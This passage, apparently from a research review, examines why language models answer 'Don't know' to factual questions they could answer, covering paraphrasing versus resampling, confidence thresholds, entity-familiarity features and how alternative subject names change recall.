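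In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) wanted a method that needs no training answers. They took 12,500 Wikidata facts, 500 for each of 25 relations, and wrote one question template per relation. A program produced 29 variants of each question by swapping in synonyms, translating into five other languages and back, and deleting common words. They added up the probabilities the model gave each distinct answer across all 30 prompts and took the answer with the highest sum.

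Accuracy rose for three of the seven models and fell for the other four, including the largest. Simple vote counting, which they tested on four of the models, lowered accuracy. They blamed the poor quality of the variants, and their example supports this. The original question, "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", correctly produced "Heidelberg". The variants included "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer swallow?" and a question about "the goodly places". Across the 30 prompts, the wrong answer, "Erlangen, Germany", received seven votes and "Heidelberg" received four.

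That count was even more lopsided than it looks, because the four prompts that produced "Heidelberg" were identical. Three of the translations had returned the original question unchanged. No real rewording produced the right answer, and even "Where's Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" produced Erlangen. Better paraphrases might not have recovered this fact, but they did help overall. When Kamoda and colleagues had GPT-3 write the paraphrases and dropped one relation that was hard to reword, three of the four models they retested improved. The exception was again the largest.

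They found a more consistent benefit in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They defined confidence as the winning answer's share of the total score. Combining prompts made high-confidence answers right more often in all four models they compared. Agreement between phrasings can therefore help us decide which answers to keep, even where combining the phrasings doesn't improve the answers. LMCRAWL's two-wording rule uses agreement in this way.

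### Did paraphrasing recover the same facts?

Cohen and colleagues write that they "later recover some of these lost facts" through paraphrasing. But we can't tell from their totals whether the facts gained are the ones that were lost, so the extra facts could have come from several other sources.

One possible source of the extra facts is new questions, since a second name for the subject could put "doctoral advisor" on the list of relations when the first had not. The resulting fact would be new, but the model had never declined to give it. This can't explain the gain from paraphrasing only the relation, which used one name and therefore one list. That row of the ablation is better evidence for recovery, but it isn't conclusive, because many relations have several objects. A paraphrase could add Obama's second daughter when the model had already answered the question with the first.

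Some of the extra facts could also be duplicates that the 0.85 cut-off let through. For two triples of equal length, the overlap score, called token F1, is the share of words they have in common. "Alan Turing, occupation, mathematician" and "Alan Turing, profession, mathematician" share three of their four words, so they score 0.75 and both stay. The filter catches triples that differ in one word only if they are at least seven words long. If the list for one name contained "occupation" and the list for another contained "profession", the same job could count as two facts.

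The gain in facts may also come from the extra attempts, since a system that asks more often tends to find more even if the new wordings are no better than the old one. In the ablation, sampling three answers per query raised the one-hop total by more than paraphrasing did, though precision was much lower and the sampling may also have lengthened the lists of relations.

None of this shows that the recovery was small. The two-wording rule can discard true facts, so the net gain could be smaller than the number of declined queries for which a paraphrase recovered the fact.

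Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tracked how rephrasing affected individual questions. They gave 13 models several checked paraphrases of each question and graded the replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3 percent of the original questions, and "correct" was the most common grade across the phrasings for 38.4 percent. The total barely changed, but GPT-4.1 lost 11.3 percent of the questions it had got right and gained 7.2 percent of the rest, each a little over four questions in every hundred. GPT-4o lost about six in every hundred and gained about three.

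Rephrasing brings out answers that the original question missed, but a majority rule can lose as many as it gains. The strict rule used here counted a question with three correct replies and five refusals as not attempted, whereas a rule like LMCRAWL's could have accepted the answer. It also grouped different wrong answers under one grade, so a vote on the answers themselves might do better. The 7.2 percent includes both questions that GPT-4.1 had declined and questions it had got wrong, so even this study doesn't measure recovery from abstention separately.

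Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own paraphrases before giving a single answer. For GPT-4.1, correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 percent, while wrong answers barely changed, from 50.0 to 50.2 percent. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, but wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. GPT-3.5 thus gained about nine wrong answers for every correct one, which looks much more like forcing the model to answer than like recovering facts. GPT-4o declined to answer more often and gave fewer correct and fewer wrong answers.

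### Is rephrasing better than asking again?

Resampling means giving the model the same query again and drawing a new random answer. It avoids the risk that a paraphrase changes the meaning, and it saves the work of writing one. Rephrasing is therefore worth the extra work only if it gives better results than resampling.

In theory, the advantage of rephrasing a question over repeating it depends on how much the chance of success varies between phrasings of the same fact. Suppose half of the phrasings succeed 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, for an average of 50 percent. If we pick a phrasing at random and the model declines to answer, there is a 90 percent chance that we picked a poor phrasing. Asking again in the same words would then succeed only 18 percent of the time, while a new random phrasing would succeed 50 percent of the time. If every phrasing had a 50 percent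 chance, a new one would have no advantage.

Some evidence suggests that rewording a prompt changes a model's answers more than sampling again with the same wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined how answers shift when someone alters a detail in a prompt. Fourteen shifts stood out against the variation from repeated sampling, but only two of them still stood out against the variation from paraphrasing. The two tests also differed in other ways, so paraphrasing may not explain all of that difference.

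Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison of rewording and resampling in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. They gave four models ten attempts at each of 164 programming problems, either repeating the same prompt or rewording the problem. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed a set of hidden tests. With the best of three rewording methods, the models solved between 6.5 and 13.7 percent more problems than with the same prompt repeated, depending on the model. Picking the best of three methods somewhat overstates the advantage of rewording, and the ten attempts don't include the extra calls needed to write the new wordings.

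The advantage did not carry over to voting. On a set of mathematics problems where the most common answer won, varying the prompts gave no consistent improvement over resampling. Wang and colleagues explain why. If each attempt is right with chance $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

which approaches 1 whenever $p$ is above zero. A majority vote approaches the right answer only if that answer is more likely than every other single answer. If the right answer has a chance of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.4, more attempts make pooling more likely to contain the truth and make voting more likely to miss it. Varying the prompts spreads the attempts over more answers, which is good for pooling but may do nothing for a vote.

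Some results for voting are positive. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested small models that answer questions about images, comparing greedy decoding on altered inputs with random sampling on unaltered ones. Altering the inputs gave better results, including when the most common answer was chosen. We can't learn much about withheld facts from either study. In programming, tests can pick out a correct attempt, but factual questions usually have no such tests.

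### An experiment that would decide

Faghih and colleagues followed individual factual questions but did not compare rephrasing with resampling. Wang and colleagues made that comparison, but for programming and mathematics. An experiment on withheld facts would need to do both:

1. Ask a model a large set of questions with known answers, using "Don't know" prompting, and keep those it declines.
2. Put each declined question to the model in four new phrasings, once each, and also four more times in the original wording, at the same temperature.
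3. Apply the same acceptance rule to both sets of answers.
4. Count the questions that only rephrasing recovered and those that only resampling recovered.

Comparing the methods question by question avoids the problem with totals, because new relations and duplicate triples can't enter the count. Suppose only rephrasing recovered the answers to 60 questions, and only resampling recovered the answers to another 30. If the methods were equally good, we would expect 45 each, and a 60–30 split would be about three standard deviations from that. The same comparison on questions about invented people would show how many false answers each method adds.

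The methods being compared should also use the same amount of compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) illustrates this with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven calls, so the fair comparison is with seven independent attempts and a vote. In that comparison, Self-Refine did worse than resampling in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Similarly, when paraphrasing is compared with repeating the original wording, the original should get extra draws to match the compute used to write the paraphrases.

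Someone would also have to check that the paraphrases ask the same question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives an example where a question about a person's nationality became one about ethnic background. Accuracy was 37.0 percent on the original questions, 27.4 percent on paraphrases that a program wrote without the right answers, and 36.4 percent on those it wrote with them. The paper found no cases where paraphrases written with the answers gave the model a clue, but this could happen, so it would be safer to write them without the answers and have people discard any that ask something else. Testing subject and relation paraphrases separately would also show which kind recovers more of the questions the model declined to answer.

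## Why does a model say "Don't know" to a question it can answer?

That experiment would count the abstentions that rephrasing can undo, but it wouldn't explain why the model abstained. The simplest explanation is that the model gives its best answer only when its confidence in that answer is above a threshold, and otherwise replies "Don't know". Confidence here means the probability the model gives the answer, or another internal signal that tracks that probability. If so, the model will decline a question it could have answered whenever the question's phrasing leaves its confidence below the threshold.

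### Why a threshold loses facts

Even an ideal threshold loses facts. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and "Don't know" earns nothing. A model with a chance $p$ of being right gains $p - k(1-p)$ points on average by answering, so it should answer only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "Don't know" scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent confident. Suppose it is 60 percent confident on each of 100 questions and would get 60 of them right. It is working correctly if it declines all 100, which avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. More accurate confidence would help only if it distinguished the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong.

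OpenAI argues that most training and evaluation rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, which amounts to setting the threshold $k$ near zero. Developers who want fewer false statements have to raise the threshold despite this incentive.

There is good evidence that models do something like this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and measured how confident four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, were in the options they chose. It then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer, and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer. In fact, the correct answer was always among the options, including when a model abstained.

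They modelled the chance of abstaining as

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,c + \beta_D\,d)$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence in the first round, $d$ is a measure of the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The threshold is the confidence at which answering and abstaining are equally likely. It is a soft threshold, so near it a small change in confidence alters the chance of an answer without settling the matter. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as the alternatives they tested, which included the question's topic and how well retrieved reference text matched it.

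To test whether low confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. They built the vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, all of them correct. Gemma abstained less when they added the vector and more when they subtracted it. The test is slightly circular because they ranked the answers by the gap between confidence in the best option and confidence in abstaining, so the vector may carry some of the tendency to abstain. But the models also changed how often they abstained when told what confidence to require, and that result doesn't depend on the vector.

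The study also suggests why models decline some questions they can answer. In a separate step, the models rated their own confidence in words. These ratings helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities, but they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. If models decline partly on the basis of these ratings, they will withhold some correct answers that they would have given based on the probabilities alone.

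### How examples and training move the threshold

Examples of "Don't know" can create a threshold by making that reply more probable. Suppose that, without examples, a model gives "Don't know" a probability of 5 percent and its best object 40 percent, and that the examples multiply the weight on "Don't know" by ten. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100 percent, "Don't know" has 34 percent and the object has 28 percent, so greedy decoding outputs "Don't know". An object that started at 60 percent would end at 41 percent and still come first. With these examples, the model gives the object only if its original probability was above 50 percent, ten times that of "Don't know".

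Greedy decoding also compares "Don't know" with each possible answer separately. If a model asked where Turing was born gives "Don't know" a probability of 34 percent, "London" 30 percent and "Maida Vale" 25 percent, it outputs "Don't know", even though the two correct answers total 55 percent. Asking for the city of birth could move most of that 55 percent to "London" and produce an answer, without changing what the model has encoded.

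Real examples probably affect some questions more than others, although this arithmetic assumes they affect all questions equally. Most of the "Don't know" examples in LMCRAWL's prompt were about obscure subjects, so the model may have become more likely to say "Don't know" whenever a subject looked obscure.

Fine-tuning can make a model decline a question even though it would complete the same statement as plain text. In this later training, the model learns to behave as an assistant and, among other things, to avoid making up answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with pickleball. When they put the same thing as a user's question, the same model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.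 *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 also trained their chat models to decline.

Moving a threshold changes how many questions the model declines, but doesn't make its confidence a better indicator of which ones it should decline. This may be why fine-tuning improved the small model's precision so little in DeclineCraft.

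### Features for familiar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal that could drive such decisions. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

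Across all four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers of the model. The main known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and the main unknown-entity feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". These features indicate whether the model can recall facts about the entity in general, not whether it can recall the particular fact in the question.

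Lindsey and colleagues traced how such features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known entities and known answers suppress it. The model therefore declines to answer unless something counteracts this default.

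Both groups of researchers tested these accounts by strengthening or weakening features while the models processed a question.

| Model | Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 questions on unknown entities | Strengthen the unknown-entity feature | Declined almost every question |
| Gemma 2 2B | The same | Strengthen the known-entity feature | Declined slightly less often |
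| Gemma 2 2B | The same | Remove the unknown-entity direction from the parameters | Declined far less often |
| Gemma 2 2B | A famous basketball player | Strengthen the unknown-entity feature | Declined |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wilson Brown, a non-existent player | Strengthen the known-entity feature | Made up an answer |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Batkin | Strengthen the known-answer features | Named an apparently random sport, such as chess |
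| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Weaken the known-answer features | Sometimes gave words like "Hypothetical" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Strengthen the unknown-name features | Did not decline |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A paper by Josh Batson, a little-known researcher | Strengthen the known-answer features | Made up an answer |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher | Weaken the known-answer features | Eventually declined |

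Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the Claude work, adds that weakening the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features also made the model claim that Batkin plays chess.

Without any intervention, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Recognising a name can therefore make a model less likely to decline a question, even when it lacks the fact.

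Strengthening a feature for unfamiliarity was enough to make Gemma decline a question about a famous player, but not enough to make Claude do so. The two features are not equivalent, so the difference may only mean that the Claude circuit has other parts. Lindsey and colleagues say they have probably captured only part of that circuit.

Most of these interventions were also very strong. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as large as the model's own activity at that point, and Lindsey and colleagues needed strengths well above the features' natural levels. So we know that the features can control whether a model declines, but not how much they do so in ordinary use. Kumaran and colleagues used much smaller vectors, between 1.5 and 6 percent of the model's own activity, which makes their experiment better evidence about ordinary use, but those vectors represent confidence, not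 familiarity. The Claude results also come from a handful of prompts, chosen from the roughly one in four where the method gave a satisfying explanation.

### Could a more familiar name lift an abstention?

These findings suggest how paraphrasing the subject could recover a withheld fact. A model might decline to say where "A. M. Turing" was born because that string activates the known-entity features only weakly. "Alan Turing" might activate them strongly enough to suppress the default, and the model would then give the birthplace it had already encoded.

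This is a hypothesis. The misspelling of Michael Jordan's name shows that the way a name is written matters, not just whom it refers to, but neither study compared correct alternative names for one entity or checked whether switching names recovered a fact. A direct test would measure the features on questions that a model declines under one name and answers correctly under another. If the hypothesis is right, weakening the known-entity features under the second name should bring back the "Don't know".

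In Gemma, strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, while removing the unknown-entity direction reduced them greatly. If changing the name has similar effects, replacing a name that looks unknown to the model should recover more facts than replacing a fairly familiar name with a famous one.

Besides triggering a refusal, an unfamiliar name may also make the fact harder to recall. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the parts of Gemma that normally extract facts about an entity put less attention on its name, meaning they drew less information from it, even if the entity was a known one. A better-known name could therefore make the fact easier to recall as well as making the model less likely to decline.

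As the Karpathy error shows, if familiarity stops the model from abstaining whether or not it has encoded the fact, using famous names will produce errors as well as recover facts. The hypothesis also does little to explain relation paraphrasing, which leaves the name unchanged. Paraphrasing the relation would have to work in some other way, perhaps through the known-answer features or by directly raising the probability of the right object.

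### How easily the line moves

If many questions lie close to the threshold, trivial changes to a prompt should push some of them across it. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judgements of what a model doesn't know change with the prompt. The study compared six methods of making that judgement, which included looking at the probability of the answer, asking the model for a confidence score, asking whether it needed more information, and adding "none of the above" to the options. The researchers then inserted extra spaces or typing errors, shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions, or added one worked example.

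If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sets of questions that a method marks as unknown before and after the change, their overlap is

$$\frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}$$

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Zhao and colleagues calculated the same overlap for the questions marked as known and combined the two into one consistency score by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the score ranged from 0.27 to 0.86 for spaces, typing errors and shuffling, and from 0.04 to 0.97 for the worked example.

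The "none of the above" method is the closest to "Don't know" prompting, because the model itself chooses whether to decline. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, Mistral 7B made the same decision on 93 percent of questions, but largely because it rarely declined at all. The overlap between the questions it declined before and after was only 0.25. If it declined equally often both times, it answered about 60 percent of the questions it had declined in one version when they appeared in the other. Some of those answers must have been wrong, so this isn't a rate of recovered facts, but it does show that we can learn little from a single abstention.

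The worked example had its largest effect on the method in which the model is asked whether it needs more information. With Mistral 7B, the consistency score was 0.74 for extra spaces and 0.04 for the example. In the example, the reply to this question was "No", and the model then declined less often, probably because it copied the pattern. This single example had the opposite effect to showing a model examples of "Don't know".

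Overall scores can hide these changes. When Mistral 7B reassessed its own answers, the score for how well its abstentions matched its errors was 0.50 both before and after the small changes. But shuffling the options gave a consistency score of only 0.46, so the model was declining a rather different set of questions. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in correct answers.

The methods also gave conflicting results. For Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, two pairs of methods agreed on only 7 percent of questions. Badly set thresholds cause much of this inconsistency. Several methods set a threshold automatically from practice questions, and these thresholds ranged from 0.01, which accepts almost everything, to 0.98, which rejects almost everything. Replacing unreasonable values with 0.5 raised one method's consistency under shuffling from 0.05 to 0.48. Larger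 models weren't reliably more consistent, and some methods did worse with a 70-billion-parameter Llama than with much smaller versions.

Zhao and colleagues aimed to test the methods rather than the models, and used only multiple-choice questions. The lowest scores may exaggerate the problem for factual probing, because shuffling has no equivalent when the model writes its own answer. But extra spaces and typing errors can occur in any prompt.

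### The first token of the answer

Under "Don't know" prompting, a model that writes one token at a time must choose at the first token between "Don't" and the start of one of the possible objects. The first token also matters a great deal for wrong answers.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured a model's uncertainty at each position by the entropy of its next-token probabilities,

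$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. When Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and then fell sharply. Some fall is inevitable, since "Lon" leaves few ways to continue. More surprisingly, entropy at the first token alone separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average over the whole answer.

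They then tested what happens if a model gets past this point correctly, by supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model write the rest. Their main results cover only answers of two or more tokens, so that this cue never gives away a complete answer. Across 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, the cue corrected between 21.6 and 48.6 percent of the errors on three sets of English questions. In all but the three weakest models, it corrected more than 40 percent. It also made some right answers wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46.3 percent of 4,628 errors but spoiled 5.5 percent of the answers that had been right.

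Several controls show that the gain depends on the token being the right one:

- A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average.
- A plausible but wrong first token, taken from the model's own likely choices, lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by about 7 to 15 points.
- A general opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than one point in either direction.

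The correct first token also gives the model a clue. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. To separate guessing from recall, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer and whose correct first tokens lay outside the model's likely choices. They started the answer to each question once with its own first token and once with its partner's. When the model had originally given the two tokens similar probabilities, it continued the correct one with more confidence in 60 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance. This preference is modest, so guessing from the clue probably accounts for some of the corrected errors. However, the two Llama models tested could also answer most of those questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts by reasoning in writing.

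The cue can show where an error arose, but it can't be used to answer a new question because it comes from the answer key. Sok and colleagues tried to do without the key. They had Llama 3.1 8B start its answer with each of 36 letters and digits, then chose the result to which the model gave the highest probability. The right answer was among the candidates for 64.2 percent of questions, but accuracy rose only from 50.0 to 52.2 percent. The model usually continued the right start more confidently than most of the alternatives, but less confidently than the wrong start it already preferred.

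The experiment is also more informative about wrong answers than about abstention, because the prompt asked for only the exact answer and offered no way to decline. We don't know how often supplying the correct first token would recover the answer to a question a model had declined, or how often it would merely force a guess. But the corrected errors suggest how a useful paraphrase might work. The cue worked best when the right token already ranked near the top, fixing 65.5 percent of errors where it ranked second to fifth and 30.3 percent where it ranked below 1,000th. A paraphrase that raised the right token by a few places could have a similar effect without requiring the answer in advance, whether the top token was the start of a wrong object or the "Don't" of "Don't know".

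## How much depends on the name used for the subject?

A test of whether another name can recover a fact has to change only the name. LMCRAWL's totals can't isolate the effect of the name, because its subject paraphrasing could also change which relations the model listed. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built RedirectQA, a dataset that holds the fact, the wording of the question and the right answer fixed and varies only the subject's surface form.

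### Pairs of names from Wikipedia

Each Wikipedia article has one main title, and editors add redirect pages that send readers there from other names. Someone who looks up "NYT" lands on "The New York Times". Editors also label many redirects by kind, and "NYT" carries the label "from initialisms". Nishida and colleagues went through the common labels by hand and picked 33 that mark real alternative names. They left out labels such as "from books", where the title of a book can lead to the article on its author. They then sorted the 33 labels into three types:

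- aliases and abbreviations, such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder
- spelling variants, such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy
- typical errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo

The facts are Wikidata triples covering 16 relations, such as occupation. To limit ambiguity, Nishida and colleagues dropped entities that shared a main title with another entity, as well as alternative names that matched some entity's English label in Wikidata. This left 14,672 triples and 30,560 combinations of a triple and a name. Of these combinations, 15,888 use an alternative name, and each is paired with the same question under the main title. Aliases and abbreviations account for 8,667 of the pairs, spelling variants for 4,928 and typical errors for 2,884; some names belong to more than one type.

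They tested 13 models, ranging from Pythia 410M, a very small research model, to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each prompt began with 15 answered questions about other relations. None of these examples showed the model how to decline to answer, so RedirectQA mostly measures how a new name changes answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, more than how it affects abstention.

### How often the answer changes

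Before building the full dataset, Nishida and colleagues added redirects to PopQA, an existing set of questions about entities, and tested Pythia 12B on 14,489 pairs. In 23.7 percent of them, the model answered correctly with one name for the subject and incorrectly with the other.

In 2,821 of these flips, the model was right under the main title and wrong under the alternative. The other 608, about 18 percent, were recoveries, where the model was right only under the alternative. Switching from the title to the alternative lost 40 percent of the right answers and corrected 8 percent of the wrong ones. If someone asked under both names and always knew which answer to keep, accuracy over all the pairs would rise from 49 to 53 percent. Trying several names would recover more, since the average PopQA entity had more than three alternatives, but how much more can't be calculated from totals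 over pairs.

The clearest breakdown by type comes from a smaller first version of the dataset, which Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025) described in the Japanese paper *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*. They tested only Pythia 12B.

| Type of alternative name | Pairs | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases and abbreviations | 4,731 | 351 of 1,117 (31.4%) | 215 of 3,614 (5.9%) |
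| Spelling variants | 7,104 | 478 of 3,028 (15.8%) | 235 of 4,076 (5.8%) |
| Typical errors | 705 | 52 of 181 (28.7%) | 21 of 524 (4.0%) |
| All | 12,468 | 870 of 4,303 (20.2%) | 471 of 8,165 (5.8%) |

Aliases and abbreviations lost right answers about twice as often as spelling variants did, but the two types corrected wrong answers at almost the same rate. This comparison is rough because the types cover different entities, but it suggests that many recoveries don't need a new name. A missing accent or full stop may be enough to change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely, much as extra spaces changed which questions a model declined to answer.

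Flips made up only 10.8 percent of these pairs, less than half the 23.7 percent on PopQA, although the model was the same. More than half of the alternative names here were spelling variants, and the model got only 35 percent of the pairs right under the title, so it had fewer right answers to lose. The scoring also differed. The PopQA figure is therefore not a fixed property of Pythia 12B or of language models in general.

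In the larger 2026 test, answers across the 13 models were again most consistent for spelling variants and least consistent for aliases and abbreviations, with typical errors generally in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long names were easier, possibly because they keep words that help to identify the entity. Larger models were more consistent within several families, with some exceptions, but flips still occurred in Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. The pattern was much the same when Nishida and colleagues reworded every question. None of these models is close to today's best, which may well flip less often.

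Pythia 12B gave these answers in the two versions of the study:

| Question | Main title and answer | Other name and answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta: DJ | Jack Back: actor | Lost |
| Birthplace | Theodore Hook: London | Alfred Allendale: New York | Lost |
| Sport | Carl Pavano: baseball | Karl Pavano: ice hockey | Lost |
| Father | Howard Graham Buffett: Warren Buffett | Howard G. Buffett: Howard Buffett | Lost |
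| Sport | José García Castro: baseball | Pepillo II: soccer | Recovered |
| Occupation | George Clanton: boxer | Mirror Kisses: singer | Recovered |
| Birthplace | J. M. Coetzee: Cape Town | J M Coetzee: Cape Town | No change |

The two recoveries show that Wikipedia's preferred title isn't always the best name to use with a model. George Clanton and Mirror Kisses are stage names of the same singer, and Nishida and colleagues note that more of the records released as George Clanton have their own Wikipedia articles. Yet Pythia 12B gave the right occupation only when the query used the name Mirror Kisses.

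### Does the model need to have seen that name often?

The losses may occur because a model learns facts separately for each name, so a query with a rare name recovers few of them. Accuracy should then depend on how often that name appears in the training text. If the model instead learns facts about the entity and can recall them from any of its names, accuracy should depend on how often the entity appears under all its names combined.

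Nishida and colleagues could check this for ten of the models, because their developers had published the training text. They used a program to link each mention in the text to a Wikipedia entity. For every name in the dataset, they then counted the mentions of the entity under any name (entity frequency) and the mentions that use exactly the name in the question (name frequency).

For Pythia 12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.218 with entity frequency and 0.183 with name frequency, both on a logarithmic scale. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These two figures can't settle the matter, because an entity that people mention often will usually have frequent names as well. A partial correlation deals with this by holding one count fixed. Among names that appear equally often, it measures whether the model does better on those that belong to more frequently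 mentioned entities. If $r_{EA}$, $r_{NA}$ and $r_{EN}$ are the ordinary correlations between entity frequency $E$, name frequency $N$ and accuracy $A$, then

$$\rho(E, A \mid N) = \frac{r_{EA} - r_{EN}\,r_{NA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{EN}^2)(1 - r_{NA}^2)}}$$

Swapping $E$ and $N$ gives the partial correlation for name frequency.

| Names tested on Pythia 12B | Entity frequency, name frequency held fixed | Name frequency, entity frequency held fixed |
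|---|---|---|
| All names | 0.142 | 0.074 |
| Main titles only | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Alternative names only | 0.146 | 0.064 |

The row for main titles is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stores a separate record for each name. Suppose the training text mentions two entities equally often, but nearly always uses the main title for the first and often uses other names for the second. If each name had its own record, the model should answer questions that use the main title more accurately for the first entity. The figure of −0.009 shows no such advantage. Mentions of "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" apparently help a model answer questions about "Pelé". In the other nine models, the figure is also never clearly above zero.

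But the choice of name does matter. Among alternative names, the more frequent ones worked better even when the entities were equally frequent, and the flips would be hard to explain if all names worked equally well. Nishida and colleagues conclude that access to a fact is partly tied to the name and partly shared between names.

This conclusion is tentative. The effects are small, and the two counts together account for only about 5 percent of the variation in Pythia 12B's accuracy. Which count matters more also depends on the model. In OLMo 2 32B, the largest of the ten, the partial correlation among alternative names was 0.114 for name frequency and only 0.065 for entity frequency. For main titles, most mentions of an entity use its title, so the two counts are closely correlated (the published figures imply about 0.83). This makes their effects hard to separate, and if the program counted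 one of them less accurately, that one would look less important than it is.

The analysis also covers only names that the program found at least once in the training text, which for Pythia is about 14 percent of the dataset. Very rare names could have distorted the results for alternative names, so Nishida and colleagues repeated that part of the analysis with names that appeared more than ten times. For Pythia 12B, entity frequency still had an effect (0.165), but the effect of name frequency (0.053) was no longer statistically significant. In the OLMo models, both effects remained.

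They also asked Pythia 12B whether two names belonged together, with questions like "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered yes for only 33 percent of the true pairs and 29 percent of false pairs made by changing a letter or substituting a similar entity, which is barely better than chance. It answered yes less often for true spelling variants (31 percent) than for true aliases and abbreviations (39 percent), although its factual answers carried over better between spellings. So a model can use a fact under two names without being able to confirm that they refer to the same thing. Pythia 12B was not trained to follow instructions, though, so the yes-or-no format may explain part of its failure.

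### Did the name give the answer away?

In both examples of recovery, the new name suggests the answer. "Mirror Kisses" sounds like a music act, so "singer" is a natural guess even for someone who has never heard of it. "Pepillo II" follows a style familiar from Spanish football, where a numeral could distinguish players with the same nickname. The model may therefore have guessed from the names instead of recalling facts about these people.

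Soon after Petroni and colleagues published their benchmark, *E-BERT* (2019) observed that BERT predicted the native language a person's name suggested, whether or not it was correct. This works well for most people but fails for someone like Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. If BERT recognizes "Jean" or "Marais" as a common French name, a correct answer about the actor Jean Marais is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about him. The paper therefore introduced a version of the benchmark without the most helpful names. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) found that models could even use names to predict facts missing from their training text, such as the native language of the Go player Nie Weiping.

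In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of these, or 42 percent, probably relied on surface cues, such as words shared by the subject and the answer or names that suggest a nationality. In another check, they marked 365 of the facts as unlikely to be memorised because few people look up the subject.

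They also generated facts about invented people, which no model can have learned. They kept a prediction only if it was among the model's top three under at least five wordings of the relation, and still collected thousands of predictions from each of three models. This is a problem for any method that relies on agreement between wordings, such as LMCRAWL's two-wording rule. A model can repeat a guess prompted by the name under every rewording of the relation, because the name stays the same.

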